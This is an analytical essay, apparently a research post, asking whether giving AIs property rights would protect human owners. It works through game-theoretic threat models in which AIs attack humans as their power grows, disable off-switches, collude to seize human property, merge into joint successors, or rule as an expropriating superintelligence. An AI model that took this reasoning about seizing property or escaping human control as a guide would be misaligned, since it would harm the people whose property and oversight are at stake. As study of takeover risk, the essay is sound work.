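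Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40 percent. Now suppose the two sides have 100 units to divide every year for eleven years. The winner of a war in any year gets everything from then on, less the 20 percent the war destroys. The odds are even in the first year, but from the second year the AIs would win nine times out of ten.

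An even split would give each side 550 units over the eleven years, against an expected 440 from a war in the first year, so both would prefer to split. But from the second year the AIs could expect 72 units a year from fighting (90 percent of 80), so they would leave the humans at most 28. Even if the AIs handed over all 100 units in the first year to make up for this, the humans would get 100 plus ten times 28, or 380, which is still less than the 440 they can expect from attacking at once. So even if the AIs sincerely offered an even split, the humans would attack, or the AIs, expecting this, would attack first.

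Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces this kind of breakdown to shifts in power that are both large and fast. A slow enough shift can keep the peace while humans gradually lose most of what they had. In the example, suppose the AIs' chance of winning rose from 50 to 90 percent by only 4 points a year. Humans would never gain by attacking if they received 72 units in the first year and 6.4 fewer each year after that. There would be no war, but by the eleventh year humans would be down to 8 units.

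When Filan raised the problem, Salib said one should be "medium worried" about it. If both sides can foresee a date after which trade will bring no benefit, they will expect war on that date and start it sooner, and a shift in power makes this worse. He said AI rights aren't "one weird trick" for making AI safe. He hopes that trade would keep the peace for a while, and that humans could use the time to bring AIs under further laws. For instance, an AI might accept limits on its own growth in return for secure rights.

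### What could make the promise hold

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the problem of shifting power because it makes both sides richer. In the example, though, trade would need to raise the yearly total from 100 units to at least 144 for the AIs' half to match the 72 they could expect from fighting. Those extra 44 units would have to come from dealing with humans and disappear in a war, so this solution also depends on how much human work is worth.

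Another remedy is to slow the shift. Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to record what they use computing power for. A court would set the penalty for a breach by how far it had helped the AI towards escaping control, even if it had not yet done any harm.

Humans could also keep the means to make a war more destructive, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if they were about to lose. If this raised the share of resources that a war destroys from 20 to 50 percent, AIs with a 90 percent chance of winning could expect only 45 units a year from fighting, so they would keep to an even split. An off-switch that worked some of the time would have a similar effect. But the AIs would gain by disabling any such system, and humans would have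 to keep it working as the AIs grew more capable. Once an AI held decisive force, humans would by definition have no such threat left.

Some experts worry that AI rights would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts routinely balance rights against one another, and that the law could allow an off-switch for AIs with rights if its use followed due process. That may well be correct as law, but an AI that expected humans to use the switch on it would still have the motive for attack that Salib and Goldstein's argument begins with.

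In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states could make AIs legal persons but for now should not. Companies could use such persons to escape blame, and someone who won a lawsuit against an AI without assets could not collect damages. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly answers this objection, because their AIs would have earnings, and Salib suggested to Filan that an AI could pay off a large judgment over time. Chesterman's point that licences, liability and sanctions all presume a state able to compel obedience is harder to answer, because a superintelligence might evade such control. If it did, the duties meant to slow the shift in power would fail when humans most needed them.

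*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable property rights in their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and in the hardware they need. It relies less on trade. AIs would accept the arrangement partly for protection against each other, and if one tried to seize power, the rest would join humans in stopping it. A human owner's safety would then depend mainly on whether the other AIs saw an attack on her as a threat to themselves, rather than on whether they had work for her.

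## Would many AIs respect human property to protect their own?

Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade applies to humans only while AIs want their labour. Another argument would also cover a shareholder who doesn't work and lives on dividends. If many AIs need property rules to deal with each other, each might leave her shares alone because taking them could weaken the rules that protect its own holdings.

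### From a retirement abroad to Alaska

In a blog post called *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson compared choosing which robots to live among with choosing a country to emigrate to. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would ask whether she could prosper in a country and whether anyone would rob her, not whether its people were short and sickly or how they answered a survey of values. He therefore thought two groups were worrying about the wrong thing. When he asked his law and economics students in 2009 what kind of robots they would like to live among, most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. Around the same time, a workshop of about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots had to have the right values.

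Hanson thought that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. They will have few skills to offer, so they will mainly care whether the locals respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

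This argument depends almost entirely on humans and robots living under the same law. Portuguese law protects a pensioner who moves to Portugal, but the Portuguese have reasons to include her. They grow old too, her own government would complain if they robbed her, and they want more pensioners to come. Humans living among superintelligent robots would have no outside government to complain on their behalf and nowhere else to go. Hanson's post doesn't explain why the robots would want to include them.

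Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, at first doubted Hanson's claim and then worked out a reason it might be true. She had assumed that an AI would rob a person as soon as the property was worth more than the trouble of taking it, but she was considering only one AI and one person. Among many agents, she argued, law amounts to a commitment by a large majority to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must win over most of the power in the world before the rest find out. Even agents with no kindness have good reason to report such a plot. They also have reason to fear its success, because its members would then belong to a smaller group that has just learned how to rob minorities, and some of them will be the minority next time.

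Grace noted that people don't gang up to rob the left-handed, but that this could be because of sympathy rather than law. She considered criminals, hated minorities and the dead a better test, because many people wouldn't mind robbing them. She thought these groups still fared much better than they would without law, though she hadn't looked into it extensively.

Grace also saw two ways the protection could fail. First, three agents that together hold half the world's power can organise a takeover more easily than millions can. Second, if society divides cleanly into two camps, members of the stronger camp can guess what the rest of their camp will do without a risky conspiracy. They may also expect the robbery to stop with the weaker camp if no similar line divides their own. So she thought humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one body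 of law.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages, make contracts and own things, so that they would have something to lose if property rights broke down. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He argues that they don't, partly because they care about Alaskans but mostly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property. Everyone else would worry about being next, and people who expect to lose what they build have less reason to build it, so there would be less to buy with the seized wealth. That wealth would also be modest when shared out,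 at about $3,000 for each of the some 340 million other Americans.

This reasoning would hold even if every Alaskan were retired, because a homeowner in Ohio would still have cause to worry about her house. Assadi therefore thinks the argument covers humans who live entirely on income from their property. It doesn't require AIs to like or fear humans. He applies it even to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If such an AI couldn't win a revolution alone, it might get more paperclips by working, investing its wages and buying them.

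Daniel Filan, interviewing Assadi on AXRP, pointed out that Alaskans own a lot of guns and would put up some fight. He also saw a symmetry between himself and an Alaskan that he didn't see between a far smarter AI and a human who produces nothing. Alaska's two senators and people in other states who own shares in companies operating there may also help protect it. All this makes it hard to tell how much the fear of setting a precedent contributes.

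Some present owners would also lose a lot under Assadi's proposal. On AXRP he said that humans could go on owning land, data centres and companies but could no longer own the AIs themselves, just as nobody owns slaves now. The woman with a thousand data-centre shares would keep them, but an investor in a company that makes AIs would see it lose its main asset, although Assadi would consider letting the maker keep a stake in each AI's earnings.

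### How much would AIs gain by seizing human property?

Suppose four equally strong AIs own 100 units of wealth each and humans own 20. Acting together, the AIs can take everything the humans have, leaving each AI with 105. But the seizure might also make it more likely that someone later takes everything from one of them. If it adds a probability *p* of losing everything, an AI can expect to keep 105 × (1 − *p*). That is less than its original 100 when *p* is above 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. An AI that thought the seizure would raise its own risk by 5 percentage points would therefore leave the humans alone.

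If the humans instead owned 400, each AI would gain 100 and end up with 200, so the added risk of losing everything would have to exceed 50 percentage points to deter it. An AI that saw a one-in-three chance of losing everything from taking the property would still go ahead, because it could expect to keep 133, more than the 100 it already had.

| Human wealth | Human share of all wealth | Gain per AI | Added risk needed to deter seizure |
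|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 5 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 20% | 25 | 20 points |
| 400 | 50% | 100 | 50 points |
| 3,600 | 90% | 900 | 90 points |

If the AIs are equally rich and divide the proceeds equally, the added risk needed equals the humans' share of total wealth, however many AIs there are. So the fear of setting a precedent protects humans least when they own the most. Alaska has less than 1 percent of American private wealth, which puts it near the top of the table. In the future Trammell and Patel describe, the people who own capital at the transition end up with nearly everything, which would put them below the bottom row.

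Assadi doesn't expect that future. He told Filan on AXRP that AIs will command higher wages than humans, invest the money and eventually control most property, more or less whatever humans do. If he is right, humans will gradually become safer as their share of wealth shrinks, but this could take a long time. If humans and AIs each started with half of all wealth, and AIs' wealth grew by 10 percent a year while humans' grew by 5, the human share would take about 64 years to fall to 4.8 percent. Until then, AIs would have much to gain by seizing human property and little to lose, especially at the beginning, when they own almost nothing. The argument holds only if they are too weak to seize it during those years.

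An AI might also hold back because a seizure could disrupt the economy. If the disruption destroyed 5 percent of everyone's wealth, each AI in the first example would end up with 99.75 instead of 105, leaving it worse off for having taken part, even with no risk of being robbed. If humans owned 400, the disruption would have to destroy half of all wealth to have the same effect. Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' War Communism, under which Russian industrial output fell by about 80 percent. A collapse of that size would deter the AIs in both cases. But the Bolsheviks confiscated working farms and factories from the people who ran them, and it isn't clear that production would suffer much if AIs took dividends from people who did no work.

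AIs could also take only part of what humans own, which might set a milder precedent. Suppose the four AIs take half of the humans' 400, raising each AI's wealth from 100 to 150, and each then fears losing half its wealth in the same way. That loss would leave each AI with 75, so it would now take an added risk of 67 percentage points to stop them. Assadi accepts that partial expropriation is sometimes economically rational. He thinks that after a war with AIs, humans might get "less than we were supposed to get", but still something.

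### Could AIs cut out only the idle owners?

On AXRP, Filan mainly objected that AIs could easily separate humans from everyone else. Property rights are useful because they get productive agents to work and invest. If humans do nothing useful, AIs could take their property and assure every productive AI that its own property would be safe.

Assadi answered by imagining three types of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. Type A may be useful today, but better models will one day leave it with savings and no work, the same position the humans were in. If AIs have already established that they may take property from those who are no longer useful, type A can expect to lose its own, and so can every later generation that expects to be overtaken.

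Similar self-interest may help protect pensioners. Young workers don't vote to confiscate old people's savings, partly because they expect to be old themselves. But they also love their parents, and the old have votes and money. Assadi himself didn't want to rely heavily on the comparison with human retirement, because people have special norms about the old. Of these reasons, an AI might share only the expectation that it will be useless later.

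In the first worked example, that expectation could be enough. If an AI was certain to become obsolete and thought there was a one-in-ten chance that others would use the precedent against it, its added risk would be 10 percentage points, above the 4.8 needed. It wouldn't be enough if humans owned 400, especially if obsolescence was some way off. Suppose an AI gets half the value of its wealth before it becomes obsolete and half afterwards. Even if it were certain to lose everything on becoming obsolete, it would still get half the value of 200, or 100, which is what it had without the seizure.

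Filan wondered whether AIs might reach a point where they could no longer be improved, so that the best of them would have nothing to fear. Assadi thought that was far off, and that the economy might keep changing even then. An AI that was ideal for making one year's popular toy could lose its job to one better suited to making the next year's. He also asked why humans couldn't keep upgrading themselves to stay useful if AIs could. Filan answered that human brains didn't evolve to be easy to update, whereas engineers could design AIs that way.

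A more serious problem with the idea that obsolescence makes AIs cautious is that an AI doesn't need to stay productive itself to get what it wants. An AI that wants paperclips can hand its savings to a newer AI that also wants paperclips and is good at the latest jobs. The wealth then always has a productive owner, so a rule against idle owners never applies to it. A human shareholder can't do this, because even if she appointed a capable AI to manage her shares, she would still be their idle owner. The old AI does have to be sure that its successor shares its goals. If AIs can't solve that problem, they have reason to fear obsolescence, as Assadi says, but otherwise that reason largely disappears.

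Assadi also considered AIs so good that nobody would ever replace them. They might still refrain from taking human property because they employ weaker AIs. In the case he and Filan discussed on AXRP, the best AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might expect to be next and refuse to work for the same wages. The best AIs could survive the strike, but it might cost them more than the human property was worth.

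Filan replied that an AI which can copy itself could get rid of the weaker AIs and run more copies of itself on their computers. Other Americans couldn't conquer Alaska and turn its land into more of themselves, at least not quickly, so AIs might find conquest more tempting than people do. Assadi pointed out that computers are easier to destroy than land, and that AIs facing expropriation could threaten to blow up the data centre they lived in. He added that small models might always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the conquerors would have to build new ones to replace those they had removed. Both of Assadi's replies have some force, but they are reasons not to attack the weaker AIs. Humans benefit only if those AIs regard an attack on humans as a warning to themselves.

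People could already apply the reasoning Assadi expects of AIs. If they want stronger beings to spare them, perhaps they should set an example by sparing pigs. Assadi said on AXRP that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He also said that animals don't respect one another's lives, so they aren't part of any mutual arrangement. Filan had noticed that people who work on AI risk, who have thought about it, are more often vegetarian than the general population but mostly aren't. This is weak evidence against a theory on which agents spare the weak to influence the strong, since one person's diet hardly affects what a superintelligence will do.

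### A property law for AIs alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could keep strict property rules among themselves and exclude humans from them. This would suit AIs better than abolishing property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI that sees another take human property to a person who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn. That person wouldn't decide that the man was a thief and refuse to do business with him.

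Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. The mice decide by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. We can expect the humans to take over soon, even if we can't predict the date. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AIs would likewise much rather cut humans out than keep up a "joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates control almost everything on Earth.

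The mouse city example is convincing partly because the mice own most of the city. That puts them towards the bottom of the table, where fear of a precedent is already a poor deterrent. If they owned only one barn and some cheese, the residents might well leave them alone, though perhaps out of amusement. The example is therefore a reason to doubt that humans could keep nearly everything, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could keep a little.

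The hen example raises a different question, about what a theft reveals about the thief. Suppose an AI thinks that one in ten of its trading partners would rob it if they could get away with it, and it sees one of them steal a human's shares. If all AIs rob humans when they can, its estimate of the chance that this partner would rob it stays at 10 percent. But suppose that all the partners that would rob the AI would also rob a human, and only one in ten of the others would. The estimate rises to 53 percent, and the thief may find it hard to get credit.

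When a farmer takes a hen's eggs, people learn nothing about his honesty, because honest farmers take eggs too. Similarly, if AIs robbed humans all the time, nobody would conclude anything about a particular AI that did it. If such robbery were rare, an AI that robbed a human would mark itself as dangerous. Either pattern could sustain itself, much like the conventions about owners and intruders in the Hawk-Dove game. Assadi's best point is that robbery would be rare at the start, because AIs would have earned, saved and borrowed for years under the same law as humans, whereas farmers and hens have never shared such a law.

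Assadi suggests that humans and superintelligences might be able to share one property system if both begin in it, as Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach do. Amazon uses legal and software systems the man knows nothing about, yet his property is safe from Amazon. On AXRP, Assadi said the man might not understand those systems even after ten years of teaching. Filan replied that some future form of coordination might be as far beyond humans as contracts are beyond ants. Assadi, borrowing an example from Grace, said that people would happily hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand an offer. Humans can understand offers, so he thinks AIs would at least include them in simpler kinds of deals.

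But Amazon is subject to courts and police that are stronger than it is. Its restraint shows that an enforcer can protect a simple trader from a sophisticated one, though it leaves open whether an enforcer made up entirely of companies like Amazon would do so.

Societies have often protected property within a group while giving people outside it very little protection. Under English common law, until reforms in the late nineteenth century, a woman who married generally lost her money and movable goods to her husband, while the same courts carefully protected men's property. Men didn't conclude that their own savings were in danger, because the rule clearly applied only to wives and would never apply to them. American slavery also lasted for generations while white owners' property was secure. Being productive didn't protect the excluded people in either case.

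Assadi gives an example on the other side: Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote "First they came...". Niemöller initially supported Hitler and didn't object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He had been wrong to think the discrimination was somebody else's problem, but he noticed this only after it had spread. Assadi's argument works only if AIs foresee that exclusion will spread and refuse to take part in the first one. AIs may well have better foresight than Niemöller did, but they could also use it to look for a group they could exclude with less risk of the exclusion spreading.

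### Can AIs check one another's minds?

AIs might not have to judge each other's honesty from conduct. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could easily see they were trustworthy. Assadi himself said on AXRP that, before going into business with someone, he would like to simulate the person in a thousand situations to see whether they would commit fraud. If an AI could check in such ways that its trading partner had no disposition to cheat other AIs, it wouldn't need to treat the partner's robbing humans as a sign that it would rob AIs too.

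They could also build a successor together. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares the options of two AIs that want to cooperate to those of two companies. The companies can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each side keeps secrets. They can instead merge, but then their managers don't always do what the owners want. Two AIs could build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then transfer everything they owned to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this was much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, since that AI may have something to hide.

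If two equally strong AIs, one wanting prime numbers and the other telescopes, built a new AI together, it might spend half its resources on each. It would have no reason to pay humans dividends unless one of the original AIs had cared about humans, or humans had been able to bargain for their interests to be included. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, humans couldn't do this because they lack the skill to propose a trustworthy mind or to recognise a design that would cheat them.

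*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes Hanson's passage about retirement and argues that AIs that can combine their goals in this way have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves, and certainly not the same law that protects humans. Preserving today's legal institutions would then probably not protect people. This goes further than selective enforcement, because once all the AIs have merged into one owner, they no longer have a property law among themselves that humans could share.

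Assadi thinks all this underestimates how hard it is to reach an agreement. Even rational parties can fail to agree because of private information. An AI may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing the weapon or method that makes it strong, so two AIs could disagree about how much weight each deserves in a joint successor. They may also be unable to commit to a deal, because if one hands over its assets first, the other might keep its own.

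Sharing code wouldn't necessarily help. Assadi says neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and more like brains than like programs whose behaviour someone can prove. Two AIs might exchange all their weights and still not know what the other would do next year. He finds "treaty bots" the most intriguing possibility, which are AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. But one party could hide a back door that a less sophisticated party might not be able to find.

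These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will soon act as one. Merging is especially risky because an AI that misjudges the successor has given away everything it owns. Dai's point that a new AI is easier to check than an old one is plausible if someone writes the new AI's code line by line, but less persuasive if its builders train a huge network and then try to work out what it has learned, as companies do with today's leading models. Knowing the training data and procedure would help the builders, but they would still have to predict how the new AI would behave in situations it had never encountered.

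AIs could cut humans out of a property system much more easily than they could merge. They wouldn't need to prove anything about each other's minds, because each would only have to expect the others to defend AI owners and not human ones. The English husbands and American slaveholders formed similar expectations without being able to inspect each other's minds, and while disagreeing about almost everything else. So Assadi's replies on private information, commitment and treaty bots work best against the claim that AIs will do away with property altogether. To show that human owners would be safe, he has to rely on his claim that AIs won't use the difference between AIs and humans to decide whose property to protect.

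### Where would AIs draw the line?

Assadi observes that most natural ways of dividing the world don't lead to war. He sees no particular reason for the sides to be AIs and humans. Many coalitions could include both, and later there could be rival coalitions made up entirely of AIs. Different AIs would work in different companies with different human partners. He adds that today's models don't seem to have an alien culture, and he thinks the values of most leading models are closer to his own than the average person's are. The division between AIs and humans would stand out far more if humans denied AIs any rights. Slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people in general, and in 1804 Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

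Humans could protect themselves by allying with some of the AIs. In the example with 20 units of human wealth, each AI would gain 5 from a seizure that all four joined. If any two AIs could block the other two, the humans could offer two of them 6 each for protection and keep 8. But the other pair could offer one of the protectors a larger cut of the seizure, and the humans would then have to raise their offer. The humans also couldn't make the protectors keep the bargain once the danger had passed. The fourth AI has the same problem if the other three decide to rob it, but it can offer allies its own strength, while the humans can offer only property that the others are able to take.

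Shared ownership could also give human property some protection. If humans and AIs both owned shares in the data-centre company, the AI shareholders would object to anyone taking the servers. But they might not object to removing the human shareholders from the share register. If humans held 600 of the company's 1,000 shares and AIs held 400, deleting the human entries would raise each remaining share's portion of the company from 0.1 to 0.25 percent without interrupting the company's work. This would be harder if people held their shares through funds and companies that also had AI owners, but a superintelligence could presumably identify the people behind them.

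Having more AIs makes a conspiracy to rob humans harder to organize, but it also makes it more likely that some AI will try alone. Four AIs could agree on a plot in one conversation, so they would hardly face the difficulty Grace relied on, that of recruiting a large conspiracy without discovery. Filan suggested on AXRP that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating somebody, and that once one had done so the others would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one tries is 2 percent for four AIs, 39 percent for a hundred and over 99 percent for a thousand. Assadi found Filan's suggestion somewhat concerning, but hoped that AIs would police one another, since each has an interest in stopping a theft that could undermine the whole system.

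Like the large buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, AIs would have an interest in protecting human property only if they took its theft as a sign that they might be next. Assadi's whole argument about precedent depends on this belief. He reasonably explains why AIs might hold it at first, when they have long shared a property system with humans and can judge one another only by past conduct. They become less likely to hold it as they get better at examining minds. An AI that could examine its partners' minds wouldn't need to learn from how they treated humans, and an AI that could build a successor it trusted wouldn't need to worry much about becoming obsolete.

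So as long as no single AI dominates, AIs' ability to verify each other's minds probably matters more than how many of them there are. *If Anyone Builds It* treats that ability as likely, while Assadi expects verification to improve but remain imperfect. Nobody knows how well superintelligences will understand neural networks, but they will have strong reasons to try, because trustworthy partners are useful for any goal. The protection humans get from AIs being unable to see into each other's minds may therefore be temporary. It would help humans most if their share of wealth were already small.

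On AXRP, Assadi put the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at perhaps 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and maybe twice that if they don't. He thinks much of the risk that would remain even with property rights comes from one AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, rapidly outgrowing the rest of the economy and no longer depending on it.

Humans could at least avoid distinguishing human owners from AI owners in their laws and records. Grace thought it would be terrible to give the two groups different laws from the start, or separate legal systems like those of foreign nations. A share register that recorded whether each owner was a human or an AI would give any AI that wanted to remove the human owners a complete list of them, even if the register was meant to prevent fraud.

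## What would one AI without rivals do with human property?

The fear of setting a precedent restrains an AI only if another AI might one day rob it. An AI that had outgrown all its rivals would have no such fear, and no court could make it pay a dividend. It might still leave human owners something, because economists have worked out that a dictator who expects to stay in power can collect more by taxing people every year than by robbing them once, and the same could be true of an AI.

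### Why a secure ruler taxes

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed the people in his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits, including the sizeable force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people there apparently much preferred Feng to the roving bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on. Olson (1993) explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. Farmers who expect bandits to take everything grow and save little. Feng was a "stationary bandit" who kept other thieves away and took a regular share, so farmers could count on keeping the rest. They therefore produced more, which gave him more to tax.

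Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The ruler has an encompassing interest, a stake in his subjects' future output that limits how much he gains by taking from them now. Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if nobody taxed them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 20 percent brings in 16 units, and a tax of 50 percent brings in 25. A tax of 80 percent brings in only 16, because people produce just 20 units. A ruler who cares only about revenue will therefore set the tax at 50 percent. He will also build a road if it adds more than two units to output for each unit it costs, because he gets half of the increase.

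People are better off under this ruler than under roving bandits, but they keep only a quarter of what they could have produced untaxed. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority of voters who earn their living in the market will take less than an autocrat does, because they also lose income of their own when the economy shrinks. An AI with its own businesses in the human economy would have a similar reason to take less.

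Olson's argument also assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who thinks only of the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, which would include almost any share or building. A ruler with longer plans will want to promise never to confiscate anything, but no judge can hold him to it, because an autocrat's power has no such limit. Olson concluded that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible.

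Some evidence suggests that rulers who expect to last treat property better. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996) found that these rights tend to be more secure the longer an autocrat has held power. *Property rights in dictatorships* reports that monarchies, where everyone knows who will rule next, protect property better than other dictatorships do. In both cases, causation could partly run the other way, since a ruler who leaves property alone may make fewer enemies and so last longer.

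*When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson, 2001) describes rulers who plundered despite having a large stake in the economy and years of secure power. Rafael Trujillo, dictator of the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, expropriated so much land and so many businesses that he eventually controlled about 85 percent of the economy. The Somozas in Nicaragua and the Duvaliers in Haiti behaved similarly. Robinson attributes this behaviour to fear of losing power. Roads help an economy grow, but they also help opponents organise, and President Mobutu let Zaire's road system shrink from 90,000 miles to 6,000. A ruler with more to lose may therefore do more to obstruct his subjects' economic progress.

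An AI that nobody could overthrow would not need to keep people poor to protect its power, and in Robinson's model Olson's prediction holds when development doesn't threaten the ruler. But some human property might threaten even a very strong AI. People who owned data centres could train a rival, so an AI might seize those while only taxing farms and theatres.

### Punishment and escape

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson considers a series of cases, each of which puts the humans in a weaker position than the last.

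To begin with, humans can still punish the AI. Suppose they would lose 10 units from a theft. If they would lose 6 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this buys the zinc. If they would lose 14, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts that some theft would go unpunished, as some crime does today. But his model treats humanity as one player, so it misses a danger to individual owners. An AI that robbed them one at a time might never take enough at once to be worth punishing.

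Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each able to rob the people in its own area. If the AI takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc. A patient AI therefore takes only some of the zinc, and people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It would work best for people who can leave with their skills. A landowner can't move the land, and the shareholder's data centres would be nearly as hard to move. The market disappears if the AIs collude or one becomes far stronger than the rest.

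### When taxing pays better than seizing

In Thompson's model, humans have no decisions left to make once there is a single AI and nowhere to flee. The AI can trade with them, tax them every year while leaving them enough to make further production worthwhile, or seize everything. It always gets more by taxing them than by trading with them.

Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything now, T the yearly tax, and s what it can take each year after a seizure. Thompson assumes that s is less than T because a seizure leaves people with less reason or less ability to produce. Let δ be the AI's discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a gain for each year it waits. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values 100 units next year as much as 90 now.

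Taxing for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing when T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, or, rearranged:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose seizing yields 100 units this year (S) and 10 in each later year (s), while taxing yields 40 every year (T). The AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or 0.67. Seizing would give it 60 more units than taxing this year but 30 fewer in every later year, so it is worthwhile only if the AI can earn more than 50 percent a year on the extra 60. If s is 35, seizing loses the AI only 5 units a year, and the return it needs falls to just over 8 percent.

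| Yearly take after seizure (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing | Return above which the AI seizes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 30 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 35 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 40 or more | none is high enough | any |

Once s reaches T, the AI gives up nothing later by seizing now, so no degree of patience is enough.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But how much it values the future also depends on what it could do with the resources today. An AI that could double its stock of factories every year would give up two factories next year for each one it left in human hands now. Unless the human economy it taxed was growing about as fast, its effective discount factor would be 0.5, which is too low even for the top row of the table. So even an immortal AI could have good reason to seize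 human property early, while its own growth was fastest.

Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the short term, since these might be less inclined to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson also warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would behave like Olson's ruler with one year left.

Thompson suggests that a patient AI might even bind itself, by fixing its tax rate or capping its share, so that people would produce more for it to tax. But as Olson's problem implies, nobody could enforce the promise. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, gives a further reason for doubt. In his model, people divide their time between producing and guarding what they produce. Under a ruler who is no better than ordinary bandits at taking things, each person ends up with a quarter of what he could make by working undisturbed. Under a ruler who is better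 at it, people spend two-thirds of their time guarding and end up with only 4/27, about 15 percent. Total output falls by a quarter, but the ruler's own income rises slightly, so he would not commit to the lower tax even if he could. A superintelligence would presumably resemble the second ruler, because it would be very good at finding what people had hidden.

### Owners who do no work

For people who work, it is reasonable to assume that s, the AI's yearly income after seizure, is much lower than T, its yearly tax revenue. A miner who loses all his zinc every year will stop digging. But a shareholder's data centres can keep running after the AI takes them, because her ownership didn't make the servers run any better and the AI probably already operates them. If a company's servers earn 40 units a year and the AI had been taxing half of that, seizing them raises its income from 20 to 40.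 So s is twice T, and under Thompson's condition the AI seizes the servers however patient it is.

Thompson doesn't discuss a single AI without rivals. In a footnote, he appeals to comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would value human output at all. The AI would leave mundane production to people, whose work would create the tax base it wants to preserve. Even if this argument holds up against the objection that an AI can copy itself, it gives the AI a reason to look after workers but not rentiers, who aren't part of that tax base.

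Robinson points out that labour is the only factor of production in McGuire and Olson's model, and that their ruler taxes at less than 100 percent only because higher taxes reduce the amount people supply. If taxes don't reduce supply, as with existing land and servers, the ruler takes everything. A 100 percent tax on dividends could leave a shareholder with legal title to her shares but no income from them.

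Owners do contribute if they save part of their income and use it to build new data centres. A ruler who relies on those savings has to make owners feel secure, which is why Olson's long-sighted autocrat tries to convince his subjects that he won't expropriate them. But an AI that already ran most of the economy could build new data centres with its own output.

The AI might also leave owners their property to keep people working, since many people work partly to own things later. Suppose that, under a tax of one half, people earn 60 units a year from work and 40 in dividends, so the AI collects 50. If it seizes the shares and keeps taxing wages at the same rate, it collects 30 from the workers and 40 from the companies, or 70. Workers may then save and work less, but their earnings would have to fall from 60 to below 20 before the AI collected less than the original 50. Thompson's model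 leaves out the option of seizing shares while taxing wages, because his AI must either tax everyone or rob everyone.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have a weak hold on the same human property. The AI would steal any zinc that humans stockpiled, so they produce only enough to live on, which isn't worth the trouble of stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance. If the zinc is worth 50 units to it on delivery and ignoring humans is worth 30, it pays as long as its discount factor over the wait is at least 0.6. The humans then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take even the little they have. Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule.

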